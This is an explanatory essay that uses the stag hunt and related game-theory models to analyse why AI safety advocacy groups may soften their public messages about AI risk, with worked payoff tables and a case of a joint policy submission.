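# Stag hunts and coordination failure in the AI safety movement

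## What a stag hunt is, and what "risk clarity" means

A stag hunt is a situation in which everyone does best by working together, but anyone who tries to cooperate when the others don't does worse than if they had taken a smaller, safe gain alone. It is a standard model in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The name comes from a story about hunters by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Philosophers use the model to think about how societies come to cooperate. It may also describe the position of groups trying to warn the public about advanced AI.

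Suppose an advocacy group has half an hour with a legislator, and its staff believe that advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity. If they say so, the legislator may take them for cranks and never see them again. Or they can ask for something modest, such as a rule that AI companies must report accidents, keep quiet about the rest, and get a second meeting. A group that gives its full view alone may only damage itself, but if every group that visited did so, the legislator would hear the same alarming message from a dozen separate sources and might begin to take it seriously.

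The head of the French think tank CeSIA describes a case of this kind in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). Around ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. They wanted it to get them access to officials, and they worried that an official who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole letter, so the final text named no risks, not even cyberattacks. After two weeks of discussion in which it pushed its partners to name the risks, CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission naming them. Its head still calls the others' choice a defensible bet about a specific audience, and thinks a first meeting is sometimes the wrong place to be blunt.

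Perhaps all ten groups wanted to speak plainly, but each held back because it feared being the only one. Or perhaps most of them thought the vaguer letter was better. These two cases look much the same from outside. The stag hunt helps to separate them because anyone who uses it has to write down what each party would gain from each outcome.

### From Rousseau's hunters to a game

The story takes up a sentence or so in Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men* (1755). Men who hunted a deer together understood that each had to stay at his post. But if a hare ran past one of them, he would go after it "without scruple".

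Rousseau's story lacks some of the details needed to define a game. Skyrms (2001) pointed out in *The Stag Hunt*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, that Rousseau left open how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put, and whether two of the hunters might go after the same hare.

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) had already filled in some of the gaps. Lewis wanted to explain how people can share a convention, such as a language, that they never explicitly agreed on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) credits David Hume with the first systematic treatment of that question, in the eighteenth century, and Lewis with reviving it. Rousseau's hunt is the eighth of eleven examples that open Lewis's book. In Lewis's version, the hunters are in a wilderness without food. They can catch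 rabbits separately and eat badly, or catch stags together and eat well, but the stag gets away if even one hunter deserts. Each therefore stays if and only if he expects everyone else to stay.

In many of Lewis's other examples, people hardly care which option they coordinate on. Drivers, for instance, are about as happy if everyone keeps left as if everyone keeps right. Hunters, however, would much rather all end up with stag than all end up with rabbit. That difference interested Skyrms, who treated the game as a miniature of the social contract. People can live tolerably apart and would all prefer a joint arrangement, but moving to it is risky for whoever goes first. He found the same structure in Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who get nowhere unless both pull, and later wrote a book on the subject, *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2003).

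### Two stable outcomes

In the two-person version, Skyrms assigns a payoff of 4 to a hunter who goes for stag with a partner and 0 to one who goes for stag alone. A hunter who goes for hare (some authors say "rabbit") gets 3, whatever the other does. The payoffs are the same for both hunters.

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

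Two such hunters might settle on any pair of choices where neither would want to change his own if the other kept his.

- Both hunt stag. Each has 4. A hunter who switched to hare would drop to 3, so neither switches.
- Both hunt hare. Each has 3. A hunter who switched to stag would find himself alone and drop to 0, so again neither switches.
- One hunts stag and the other hare. The stag hunter has 0 and could have had 3 with a hare. The hare hunter has 3 and could have had 4 by joining in. Both wish they had chosen differently.

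Two combinations are equilibria, meaning that no player gains by being the only one to change their choice. In an equilibrium, Lewis writes, "No one regrets his choice after he learns how the others chose."

Lewis pointed out that everyone in an equilibrium might have been better off if several people had acted differently. The definition only requires that no one could have done better by acting differently alone. Two hare hunters, for example, get 3 each when they could have had 4 each by hunting stag together, but neither can do better by switching alone. A coordination failure occurs when a group settles on an equilibrium that is worse for every member than another one available to it.

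With the payoffs in the table, the failure can be rational, because the right choice depends on what a hunter believes about his partner. If he has no idea what his partner will do, hare is the better bet (the "risk-dominant" choice). Skyrms concluded that rational players can hunt the stag together, but that they need some trust to do it.

### How one number turns it into a prisoner's dilemma

Now suppose that only one payoff changes, so that a hunter who goes after hare while his partner waits for the stag gets 5 instead of 3.

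| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 5 | 3 |

If the other hunts stag, hunting hare now yields 5 and hunting stag yields 4. If the other hunts hare, hunting hare yields 3 and hunting stag yields 0. Hare is better either way, so a hunter no longer needs to predict what his partner will do. Both hunt hare and get 3, when each could have had 4 if both had hunted stag. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all of them prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

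Skyrms allows that a lone hare hunter might do slightly better than 3, because he has no competition for the hare. If he got 3.5, the game would still be a stag hunt, because hunting stag together is worth 4. It stops being one when the reward for leaving a faithful partner exceeds the reward for staying.

In a true stag hunt, a hunter who is sure the others will hunt stag does best by joining them, so nobody has to threaten him or appeal to his conscience. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same certainty doesn't produce cooperation, because a player who knows his partner will hunt stag can get 5 by hunting hare. All-hare in the second table is not a coordination failure in the strict sense, since the players have no better equilibrium to move to, and someone would have to change the payoffs to create one.

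The prospect of meeting again can change them. Skyrms worked this through with slightly different numbers, but the ones above give the same result. Suppose that after each hunt there is a 60 per cent chance of another, so a pair hunts two and a half times on average. Each player picks one of two policies: always take hare, or hunt stag until the other deserts and take hare from then on.

Two players who both follow the stag policy get 4 a hunt, or 10 in all. A permanent hare hunter who meets one of them gets 5 the first time and 3 in each later hunt, for an average of 9.5. Desertion no longer pays. But a stag hunter who meets a permanent hare hunter gets 0 and then a run of 3s, which averages 4.5, when hare from the start would have brought 7.5. Those four totals make a stag hunt. Repetition, Skyrms concluded, does not solve the prisoner's dilemma. It turns one problem of cooperation into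 another, where the difficulty is trust. (If the chance of another hunt falls below one half, the dilemma comes back.)

The choice of model also affects how people judge one another. *The Schelling Choice is “Rabbit”, not “Stag”* (2019) is a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. Its author admits to having seen prisoner's dilemmas everywhere and wondered why people defected so much. A version of the stag hunt by another writer, Duncan Sabien, changed that view.

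In Sabien's example, five hunters share whatever they catch. Each pays 5 to join a stag hunt that brings in 50, or 1 to catch a rabbit worth 3. If all go for stag, each ends up 5 ahead; if all go for rabbit, each ends up 2 ahead. If four go for stag and one for rabbit, the stag hunt fails, and the four lose 4.4 each while the fifth loses 0.4. Sabien also gives the hunters different savings. The poorest starts with 5 and has 0.6 left after one failed stag hunt, too little to pay for a rabbit hunt the next day, so it is hard to call that hunter a traitor for staying out.

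The post counts someone as defecting only if they break a promise, such as by agreeing to pay the rent and then not paying it. Someone who never signed up for another person's big project, perhaps because it doesn't seem important, has merely chosen rabbit. By that standard, the groups behind the door-opener letter betrayed nobody. Sabien's hunters may also doubt that there is a stag in the forest at all, which is different from doubting their partners. A group that thinks blunt talk would achieve nothing even if every organisation joined in would not put a 4 in the top left corner of the table. It is playing a different game from the one its critics have in mind, rather than failing to coordinate.

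### Who makes up the AI safety movement

The possible hunters are the advocacy groups, research bodies, funders and individuals working to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. ControlAI and PauseAI campaign for political action. Redwood Research and METR study and test AI systems, while GovAI works on policy. Coefficient Giving funds work in the field. These groups share no membership list or common programme, and CeSIA's head complains that they are far less united in what they ask for than the industry's lobbyists, who all want less regulation.

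As used here, "the movement" excludes developers, the companies that build frontier AI models. The boundary is blurry because developers employ many safety researchers and some of their executives warn about the technology in public.

The CeSIA post estimates that the AI safety field, excluding technical research, has only about 45 organisations and 500 people. Most of the organisations are less than five years old. In the United States, AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, so even fewer people meet with legislators. Group size affects how easily people can coordinate in a stag hunt. Hume thought two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow they owned in common, because each could tell what the other was thinking and see that the project would collapse without him. He thought a thousand neighbours could never agree. The 45 organisations, whose staff often know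 one another, fall somewhere between these cases.

### Risk clarity

If these groups share a stag, a good candidate is risk clarity, meaning an accurate, plainly stated public picture of how dangerous advanced AI may be, including what informed people believe and how unsure they are. The phrase has no established source, but many groups state the same aim in other words. CeSIA's head writes that the first step is to "collectively agree on the problem". Noah Wilson, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes public outreach as a way to foster "an informed and cautious societal response". ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* coaches volunteers in explaining the danger of extinction without sounding as if they have read too much science fiction.

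These aims overlap with risk clarity but aren't identical to it. Wilson also wants outreach to enlarge the movement and make the public cautious. Risk clarity requires only that the picture of the risk be accurate and plain, so a well-informed sceptic who explains in public why they think the danger is overstated also contributes to it.

A clear account of the risk also includes the uncertainty. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated the chance that AI systems seize control at about 45 per cent if the world carries on roughly as it is. For a world with a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown, he first estimated about 7 per cent, then raised it to about 19. A clear account for a legislator would give these numbers, say that they are one researcher's tentative estimates, and mention that the second nearly tripled on revision.

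Clarity is also different from mobilisation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages centred on existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) have not produced sustained public engagement. They point to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor feel for exponential growth and the lack of any link to their own lives. If they are right, a campaign about jobs or children may well bring more people out to protest, but it could leave them unaware that many researchers fear something much worse. A group that cares mainly about mobilisation therefore has a legitimate reason to prefer the milder message, even if it does not fear standing alone.

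Economists would call risk clarity a public good, because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. If one group spends its half hour with a legislator explaining the whole danger, and the legislator understands it, the next group meets a better-informed official. The first group can't prevent the next from benefiting, and that benefit leaves no less for later groups. Even groups with modest requests benefit. CeSIA's head observes that a recommendation adopted without its rationale is brittle, because when it becomes inconvenient, nobody in the ministry knows why it was there. An official who understands the danger has a reason to defend the accident-reporting rule that a cautious group asked for.

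The group that spoke plainly may have lost its next invitation, while the others lost nothing. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it is free riding, and it affects which of the two tables applies. Skyrms reads Hume's meadow as a stag hunt, assuming that every neighbour has to dig. If nine hundred could drain it, the other hundred might stay at home, still have a dry meadow, and come out ahead of the diggers. The same goes for a group that makes a mild request while others risk being blunt. The groups are in a stag hunt if that group would do even better by speaking up alongside the others, but if it does best by staying mild and letting them talk, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, which they cannot escape by reassuring one another.

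## When doubt about others leads everyone to the worse outcome

In a stag hunt, how confident a hunter must be that his partner will join him depends on the payoffs. In the first table, a shared stag is worth 4, a lone attempt at stag 0, and a hare 3. If a hunter thinks his partner will join with probability *p*, hunting stag earns him 4*p* on average, which exceeds 3 only when *p* is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks his partner is two-thirds likely to join therefore does better, on average, by hunting hare. If his partner has the same doubt about him, both hunt hare, and each takes the other's choice as proof that he was right.

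### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), distinguished two ways one equilibrium can be more attractive than another. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In every stag hunt, this is the equilibrium where everyone hunts stag. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the better choice for a player who is quite unsure what the others will do.

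Risk dominance in a two-person game depends on how much each player would lose by being the only one to leave each equilibrium.

- When both hunt stag, a hunter who leaves drops from 4 to 3 and loses 1. Multiplying the two hunters' losses gives 1 × 1 = 1.
- When both hunt hare, a hunter who leaves drops from 3 to 0 and loses 3. The product is 3 × 3 = 9.

Hare is risk-dominant because it has the larger product, which means the hunters lose more by leaving it than by leaving stag. But suppose the stag is worth 8 to each hunter. A hunter who switches from stag to hare now loses 5, so the product is 25 for stag and 9 for hare, and stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. A hunter does better by choosing stag if the chance of being joined is more than 3/8. For two identical hunters, stag is risk-dominant when it is worth more than 6, which is twice the value of the hare.

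The multiplication matters when the hunters' payoffs differ. If a shared stag is worth 4 to one and 13 to the other, the products are 1 × 10 = 10 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare, which narrowly favours stag. The first hunter still needs to be 75 per cent sure of his partner, but his partner's large gain from the stag gives him a reason for confidence.

When the two standards conflict, Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first, so their theory recommends stag even when it is worth only 4. One defence of that ranking is that the players know they would agree to hunt stag if they could meet, so they can choose it without meeting. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, thought this came close to assuming that groups are rational. They asked readers to imagine a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if the stranger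 declines. Both gain if both accept, but anyone less than 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept should refuse. They believed many people would hesitate even after talking to the other person. Harsanyi later gave up the ranking and made risk dominance the criterion.

### Ten groups and a threshold

Suppose ten advocacy groups are each deciding whether to speak plainly about AI risk, and officials will take notice only if at least eight do. A group that speaks plainly gets 4 if the effort succeeds and 0 if it fails. A group that stays mild gets 3 either way. As before, joining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 75 per cent, but success now requires at least seven of the nine other groups to join.

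If each of the nine other groups joins independently with probability 0.8, the chance that exactly seven join is 36 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2², or about 0.30, where 36 is the number of ways to pick the two that stay out. The chance of exactly eight is also about 0.30, and of all nine about 0.13, so the chance that at least seven join is 0.74. Speaking is therefore worth 2.95 on average, slightly less than the 3 from staying mild, so the group stays out even though each of the others is likely to join.

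The result is sensitive both to the confidence that groups have in one another and to the number who have to join:

| Groups that must speak, out of ten | Chance that enough others join, if each is 80% likely to | The same, if each is 90% likely to |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

If all ten groups have to speak, each of the others must be about 97 per cent likely to join before it makes sense for a group to join. Hume's thousand neighbours would need far more confidence, and laboratory experiments support his pessimism about large groups. Requiring seven groups instead of eight, however, raises the chance of success from 0.74 to 0.91 without any increase in trust.

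These figures depend heavily on the groups deciding independently. Suppose instead that the other nine all respond to the same event, with an 80 per cent chance that all of them speak and a 20 per cent chance that none do. Then the effort has an 80 per cent chance of success whether it needs seven groups or ten, and joining is worthwhile. Groups that expect to act together need less confidence in each partner.

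The calculation also assumes that a group staying mild gains nothing from the others' success. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, dropped that assumption. They start with lionesses in Namibia's Etosha National Park, where two drive the prey from the sides towards one or two others lying in wait. The hunt is impossible with two lionesses, works with three and better with four. In their model, each contributor gives up a fixed amount. If the number of contributors reaches a threshold, the group produces a benefit that grows with every further contributor, and everyone shares it equally, including those who gave nothing.

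Their simplest case is "three in a boat, two must row". Suppose rowing reduces a rower's own payoff by 1, and each rower adds 0.8 to everyone's payoff if at least two people row. Someone who expects neither of the others to row would expect to lose 1 by rowing. If exactly one other person rows, joining in brings a net gain of 0.6, because the two rowers together add 1.6. If both others row, joining in adds only 0.8, a net loss of 0.2, so it is better to rest.

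Suppose people in a large population keep forming boats of three at random, and the more rewarding habit spreads. With these numbers, if fewer than half the people row, rowing dies out. If more than half do, the population settles at five in six rowing and the rest free riding. So there is a tipping point, as in a stag hunt, but even above it not everyone takes part.

Pacheco and colleagues also found that small populations do worse. If the whole population is a single group, contributors are always at a disadvantage, whatever the threshold, because free riders do better than contributors within any group and people in this model copy those who do better. A member who considered only their own gain might still contribute if their contribution were decisive. With about 45 organisations, the AI safety field is small enough for this to matter if those organisations judge themselves against one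 another, as organisations competing for the same grants may.

### How a small doubt spreads

Coordination can sometimes fail with much less doubt than in a group that is 80 per cent sure of each partner. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied what they called "global games", two-person games in which each player sees the payoffs with a small error. They proved that even as the errors shrink towards zero, players who reason carefully about each other make the risk-dominant choice. In their stag hunt paper, they illustrated the argument with hunters who look around the forest and estimate how many hares there are.

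In a numerical example of this reasoning, the payoffs for hunting stag are the same as in the first table, but each of the two hunters has to estimate the value of hunting hare, and the estimate may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction. Neither had any idea of the value beforehand, and their errors are independent, so each thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than his own.

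1. A hunter whose estimate is above 4 goes for hare, whatever his partner does.
2. A hunter whose estimate is 4, or a hair below, thinks there is about an even chance that his partner's is above 4. Such a partner will take hare. Stag is therefore worth at most about 2 to him, and he takes hare too.
3. Both hunters can work this out. So a hunter whose estimate is slightly lower again now knows that a partner with a higher estimate than his will take hare. He faces the same even chance, values stag at no more than about 2, and also takes hare.
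4. The step repeats at 3.5, at 3 and at 2.5. It stops at 2, where an even chance of getting 4 is worth as much as the hare.

A second chain of reasoning runs upwards from hunters who would hunt stag in any case, because they think going after hares is worse than useless, and it also stops at 2. So if both hunters estimate the hare at about 3, both take it, although each is certain that a shared stag is worth more and that the other thinks so too. A hunter whose estimate is 3 knows that his partner's could be 3.2, and that a partner at 3.2 might think his own was 3.4. After five such steps neither can rule out an estimate of 4, so they lack common knowledge that the stag is worth hunting.

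The chain goes further with more hunters. When a hunter is undecided between stag and hare, his estimate is equally likely to rank anywhere from highest to lowest among the ten, so the number of others hunting stag is equally likely to be anything from none to nine. If eight of the ten must take part, the chance that at least seven others do is 3/10. Hunting stag is then worth only 1.2 on average, and the hunters choose hare whenever it is worth more than that. With hare worth 3, they would hunt stag only if a successful hunt was worth more than 10 to each of them, or more than 30 if all ten had to take part.

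Few people would think all this through, and Morris and Shin (2000) showed in *Global Games* that they don't need to. In a wide class of these games, a player who assumes that every possible turnout is equally likely, and picks the best option on that basis, makes the same choice as one who follows the whole chain of reasoning. Morris and Shin use the theory to explain bank runs, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to, even though they would all be better off leaving it in the bank.

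A group with no idea how many others will join could also assume that each of the other nine is independently as likely to join as not. It would then put the chance that at least seven join at 0.09, rather than the 0.3 it gets by assuming that every turnout is equally likely. Van Damme and Carlsson compared several such rules and found that they agree for two players but generally give different answers for three or more. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that games with many players and many options still have a single outcome as the errors vanish, but that this outcome can depend on the exact form of the errors.

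The chain also needs a starting point, some possible value at which hunters would take hare regardless of the others. And the hunters must be uncertain about something they share, such as the number of hares in the forest. In another version that van Damme and Carlsson worked through, each hunter has a separate small chance of running into an irresistibly good hare, and the doubt doesn't spread. With a stag worth 4 and an ordinary hare worth 3, two hunters can keep hunting stag as long as each has no more than a 25 per cent chance of being tempted away. If ten hunters all have to stay, the limit falls to about 3 per cent each.

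They thought the version that fits depends on the case. Both might apply to advocacy groups. Every group can only estimate how legislators react to blunt talk about extinction, so doubts about it could spread from group to group. A donor who dislikes one group's tone tempts only that group, and the others can allow for this without starting to doubt everyone else.

### Why populations drift towards hare

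Van Damme and Carlsson admitted that their proof requires much more reasoning than Rousseau credited people with, since his hunters gave no thought even to the next day. In another line of work, which requires less reasoning, hunters from a population meet at random, adopt whatever has been working better, and occasionally try something else for no reason.

Without those random changes, a population of hare hunters keeps hunting hare. Skyrms points out that hare hunters do better when nearly everyone hunts hare, so the few who try stag soon give it up. Random changes can move the population from hare to stag or back again. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, showed that in two-person games of this kind the population ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. Peyton Young published a closely related analysis the same year.

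The reason is that the population is much more likely to switch from stag to hare by accident than from hare to stag. Take 101 hunters with the 4/3/0 payoffs. Each has 100 possible partners, and hunting stag is better only if more than 75 of them do it. If everyone hunts stag, 26 hunters have to stray at the same time before the rest prefer hare. If everyone hunts hare, 76 have to stray at once to switch the population to stag. If each hunter has a 1 per cent chance of straying, the second accident is about 10¹⁰⁰ times less likely than the first. The population occasionally leaves the hare equilibrium but spends almost all its time there. If the stag is worth 8 instead of 4, it takes 63 strays to switch the population to hare and 38 to switch it to stag, so the population spends almost all its time hunting stag.

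This assumes that people stray equally often from good and bad situations. If satisfied stag hunters stray one time in a thousand and dissatisfied hare hunters one time in ten, the two accidents in the 4/3/0 case become about equally likely. Unequal rates may be closer to how people behave, since people in a campaign that is getting nowhere have more reason to experiment.

A population may also take too long to reach its long-run outcome for that outcome to matter. Even the easier accident, in which 26 of 101 hunters stray at once, almost never happens if each has a 1 per cent chance of straying. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) studied how quickly such populations change and concluded that history largely determines what people do in large populations where anyone may meet anyone. A population that starts out hunting stag can therefore keep doing so for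 a very long time.

### Neighbours, hubs and chosen partners

Ellison found that this changes when people deal only with a few neighbours. Suppose the hunters stand in a ring, and each plays against the person on either side, making the same choice for both. A hunter with one stag-hunting neighbour and one hare-hunting neighbour gets 4 in total from stag (4 from one, 0 from the other) and 6 from hare, so he chooses hare. Two adjacent hare hunters are therefore enough to convert everyone. Each gives the other a reason to keep hunting hare, and the hunters on either side of them switch in the next round. Hare spreads around the ring in both directions, taking 49 rounds to convert a ring of 100.

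Skyrms took this as bad news because cooperation in small, close groups can collapse very fast. But if the stag is worth 8, cooperation can spread in the same way. A hunter with one neighbour of each kind then gets 8 from stag and 6 from hare, so two adjacent stag hunters can convert the ring. Close contact speeds up the move to whichever choice is risk-dominant. For advocacy groups that mostly watch a few similar groups, it would matter a great deal whether the reward for speaking plainly together is slightly better than what they have now or several times better.

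Skyrms also describes a population in which everyone deals with one central figure, the "Huntsman", who changes his mind much less often than they do. If everyone is hunting hare and the Huntsman happens to switch to stag, the others will probably all follow within two rounds. If he switches back, so do they. The population spends about half its time hunting stag and half hunting hare, which is much better than in the random-meeting model, where it hunts hare almost all the time. A large funder or well-known organisation that most groups have to deal with might similarly move many of them at once, for better or worse.

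All these models fix who meets whom. Skyrms and Robin Pemantle instead let each hunter become more likely to return to a partner with whom he has done well. Stag hunters soon find one another, and hare hunters end up with other hare hunters, even though they do equally well with anyone. The stag hunters then get 4 each, while the hare hunters get 3. If people occasionally copy whoever is doing best, the hare hunters gradually switch to hunting stag.

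That outcome depends on people changing partners faster than they change their habits. If habits change faster, hare hunting can take over before the stag hunters have found each other. It also depends on people copying successful strategies. If they instead choose the best reply to whatever strategy they last met, the population splits permanently into stag hunters and hare hunters, and the two groups never meet.

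In Pemantle and Skyrms's model, a hunter needs only one good partner. But if eight out of ten groups have to speak out before anyone listens, three groups that find each other and speak out still get a payoff of 0. Choosing partners helps more if a small coalition can achieve something on its own that others can see and copy, such as persuading one legislator.

### Raemon's case for expecting rabbit

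The title of *The Schelling Choice is “Rabbit”, not “Stag”* refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied what people choose when they need to match one another but can't confer. The post's author, who writes as Raemon, argues that people in modern Western society should expect others to choose rabbit unless someone has gotten them to agree on stag, by making sure everyone knows that the project matters and that the others are on board. Otherwise, Raemon would assume that the project will fail or that a few people will have to do far more than their share. A few people can make up for the rest only if one person's effort can replace another's. That is possible when a project needs hours of work, but not when it needs everyone to adopt a new norm.

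Raemon bases the argument on Sabien's example of five hunters, who have good reason to be wary. Because they share the catch, a hunter who chooses stag over rabbit ends up 5.4 better off if the other four all hunt stag, and 4.6 worse off if any of them doesn't. Stag is the better bet if the chance that all four join is above 46 per cent. If the four decide independently, each has to be about 82 per cent likely to join for the chance to be that high.

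Still, the theory supports Raemon's rule only under certain conditions. When two hunters can share a stag worth 8, they should hunt it even if neither knows what the other will do. History also matters, and many communities have already settled on stag. Most people, for example, don't steal from their acquaintances, and they don't have to discuss it first. Raemon allows that some groups have such norms. A reply on LessWrong, *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, accepts that hunting stag is difficult in practice but argues that rabbit is not inevitable.

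Raemon advises choosing rabbit in general, keeping about 30 per cent of one's resources in reserve, and preferring rabbits that show others one can be trusted or that make it easier to work together later. Now and then, someone can propose a stag hunt and go ahead only if enough people commit. This fits the ten-group table, where raising each group's confidence in the others from 80 to 90 per cent turns a bad bet into a good one. The danger is that expectations reinforce themselves, because if every group reads that the others will probably choose rabbit, each has one more reason to choose it.

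People can also misjudge what the others are doing, as Raemon once did. Raemon's colleagues held regular Friday discussions about their organisation's purpose, and Raemon thought they wandered. Raemon said so, but nothing changed, so Raemon took out a laptop and mostly stopped listening, partly to punish the others. A colleague later explained that the wandering gave him room to think, and that the brisk meetings Raemon admired had never led him to a real decision. The two wanted different kinds of meeting, and the team had not yet agreed on what the stag was.

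## Which game an advocacy group is in

Raemon mistook a colleague's taste in meetings for defection, and it is easy to misread an advocacy group that waters down its message in the same way. The group may be afraid of standing alone, or it may be happy to let others take the risk. Two questions help to tell these apart:

- (a) If all the other groups spoke plainly, would this one gain by softening its message?
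- (b) If none of the others spoke plainly, would it gain by softening?

| Gains if all others speak plainly? | Gains if none do? | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma |
| No | Yes | Stag hunt |
| Yes | No | Snowdrift (or "chicken") |
| No | No | Harmony, which has no dilemma |

*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016), a study of cooperation among organisations, calls the gain in the first case "greed" and the gain in the second "fear". Both terms refer only to differences between payoffs. A group with "greed" in this sense may just be trying to keep its staff employed.

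### Four versions of one meeting

Which game a group is in depends on how much its voice adds and how much it loses by speaking plainly. Suppose two groups visit the same official. If both are mild, each gets a payoff of 3. Speaking plainly lowers a group's payoff by 2, through lost invitations or nervous donors, though the true loss may be much smaller. If both speak plainly, the official's better understanding is worth 3 to each. That understanding is a public good, so a mild group benefits from whatever a plain-speaking one achieves.

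If each plain voice adds 1.5, a group that is the only one to speak plainly gets 3 + 1.5 − 2 = 2.5, while a group that stays mild gets 4.5.

| | The other speaks plainly | The other is mild |
|---|---|---|
| **Speak plainly** | 4 | 2.5 |
| **Be mild** | 4.5 | 3 |

Softening gains half a point in either column, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises to speak won't help.

Now suppose the official writes off a lone alarmist but listens to two. The first voice adds nothing and the second adds 3.

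| | The other speaks plainly | The other is mild |
|---|---|---|
| **Speak plainly** | 4 | 1 |
| **Be mild** | 3 | 3 |

This is a stag hunt. A group does best to speak if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too, so a believable promise to speak is enough.

If instead the first group to speak gets most of the message across, adding 2.5, and the second adds only 0.5, the groups are in a snowdrift game.

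| | The other speaks plainly | The other is mild |
|---|---|---|
| **Speak plainly** | 4 | 3.5 |
| **Be mild** | 5.5 | 3 |

*If cooperation is likely punish mildly* (2013) explains the snowdrift game's name with a story about two drivers trapped by a blizzard on either side of a snowdrift. Each would like the other to do the shovelling, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Trust does harm in this game because a group that is sure the other will speak has a good reason to stay mild. In each of the two equilibria, one group speaks and the other stays mild, but two identical groups have no basis for deciding which should speak. If they can't confer and both choose in the same way, the only equilibrium has each speaking a quarter of the time, and the official hears a plain message from neither 56 per cent of the time. They would do better to take turns, which gives each an average payoff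 of 4.5, more than they get if both speak every time.

Finally, go back to two voices that add 1.5 each, but let plain speech cost only 1.

| | The other speaks plainly | The other is mild |
|---|---|---|
| **Speak plainly** | 5 | 3.5 |
| **Be mild** | 4.5 | 3 |

In this game, a group does better by speaking, whatever the other group does. A group that is mild either has misjudged what it would lose by speaking or wants something that isn't in the table.

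Reducing the losses from cooperating can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a harmony game. *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009) describes several such changes, such as taxes on some choices. A change in payoffs can produce a harmony game, where everyone ends up cooperating, or only a stag hunt, where full cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. The change may not have to be permanent. Kitts and colleagues simulated agents who copy their most successful neighbour, and found that a temporary cut in "fear" could affect cooperation even after they fully reversed it. If advocacy groups copy one another in a similar way, a funder who covered the losses of outspoken groups for a couple of years might change the groups' habits for longer than that.

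It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which game people are in. *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (2016) found that people cooperated little in prisoner's dilemmas and a lot in harmony games, but as a whole barely distinguished stag hunts from snowdrifts. Counting advocacy groups' mild statements therefore won't show whether reassurance would help or make things worse. Finding that out requires asking what each group expects to gain.

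Which game a group is in also depends on what it counts as a gain. If two groups care only about reducing the risk, and agree on what would reduce it, any given outcome is as good for one as for the other. Neither can gain by making the other worse off, so they can't be in a prisoner's dilemma. One might stay mild while the other speaks plainly, but only as a division of labour that serves the cause best. They could still be in a stag hunt, since a group that speaks plainly alone might lose access that the cause needs. A group is tempted to leave the plain speaking to others when it also cares about its own budget and invitations, as most organisations must.

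### Olson's case for expecting too little

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson made the best-known argument that groups fail to provide public goods. He argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group won't act on their common interest unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for taking part. Many social scientists had taken it for granted that people with a common interest would act on it. Olson pointed out that no major modern state has been able to support itself through voluntary contributions, despite its citizens' patriotism.

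In his model, a member who provides some of a public good bears the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit. The member will pay for it alone only if that fraction is larger than the cost divided by the total benefit. Suppose a clear public report on AI risk costs 10 and is worth 100 to the movement. An organisation that gets more than a tenth of the benefit would gain by writing it alone. But if 45 organisations benefit equally, each gets about 2.2, so none writes it, even though together they would gain 90.

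Even when a member does provide the good, it provides too little, because it ignores what another unit would be worth to everyone else. The others get that amount free, so they have less reason to add to it. The member with the most to gain therefore contributes more than its share, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He thought this might explain why large countries pay so much of NATO's costs.

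Olson sorted groups by whether their members matter individually. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* suggests that powerful states could play this role by setting safety standards for their own reasons. In a "latent" group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone, and Olson expected the group not to provide the good without coercion or separate rewards. In an "intermediate" group, no member would provide the good alone, but members notice who isn't helping, and Olson called the outcome indeterminate. The 45 AI safety organisations look like an intermediate group, so Olson's theory doesn't predict that they will fail.

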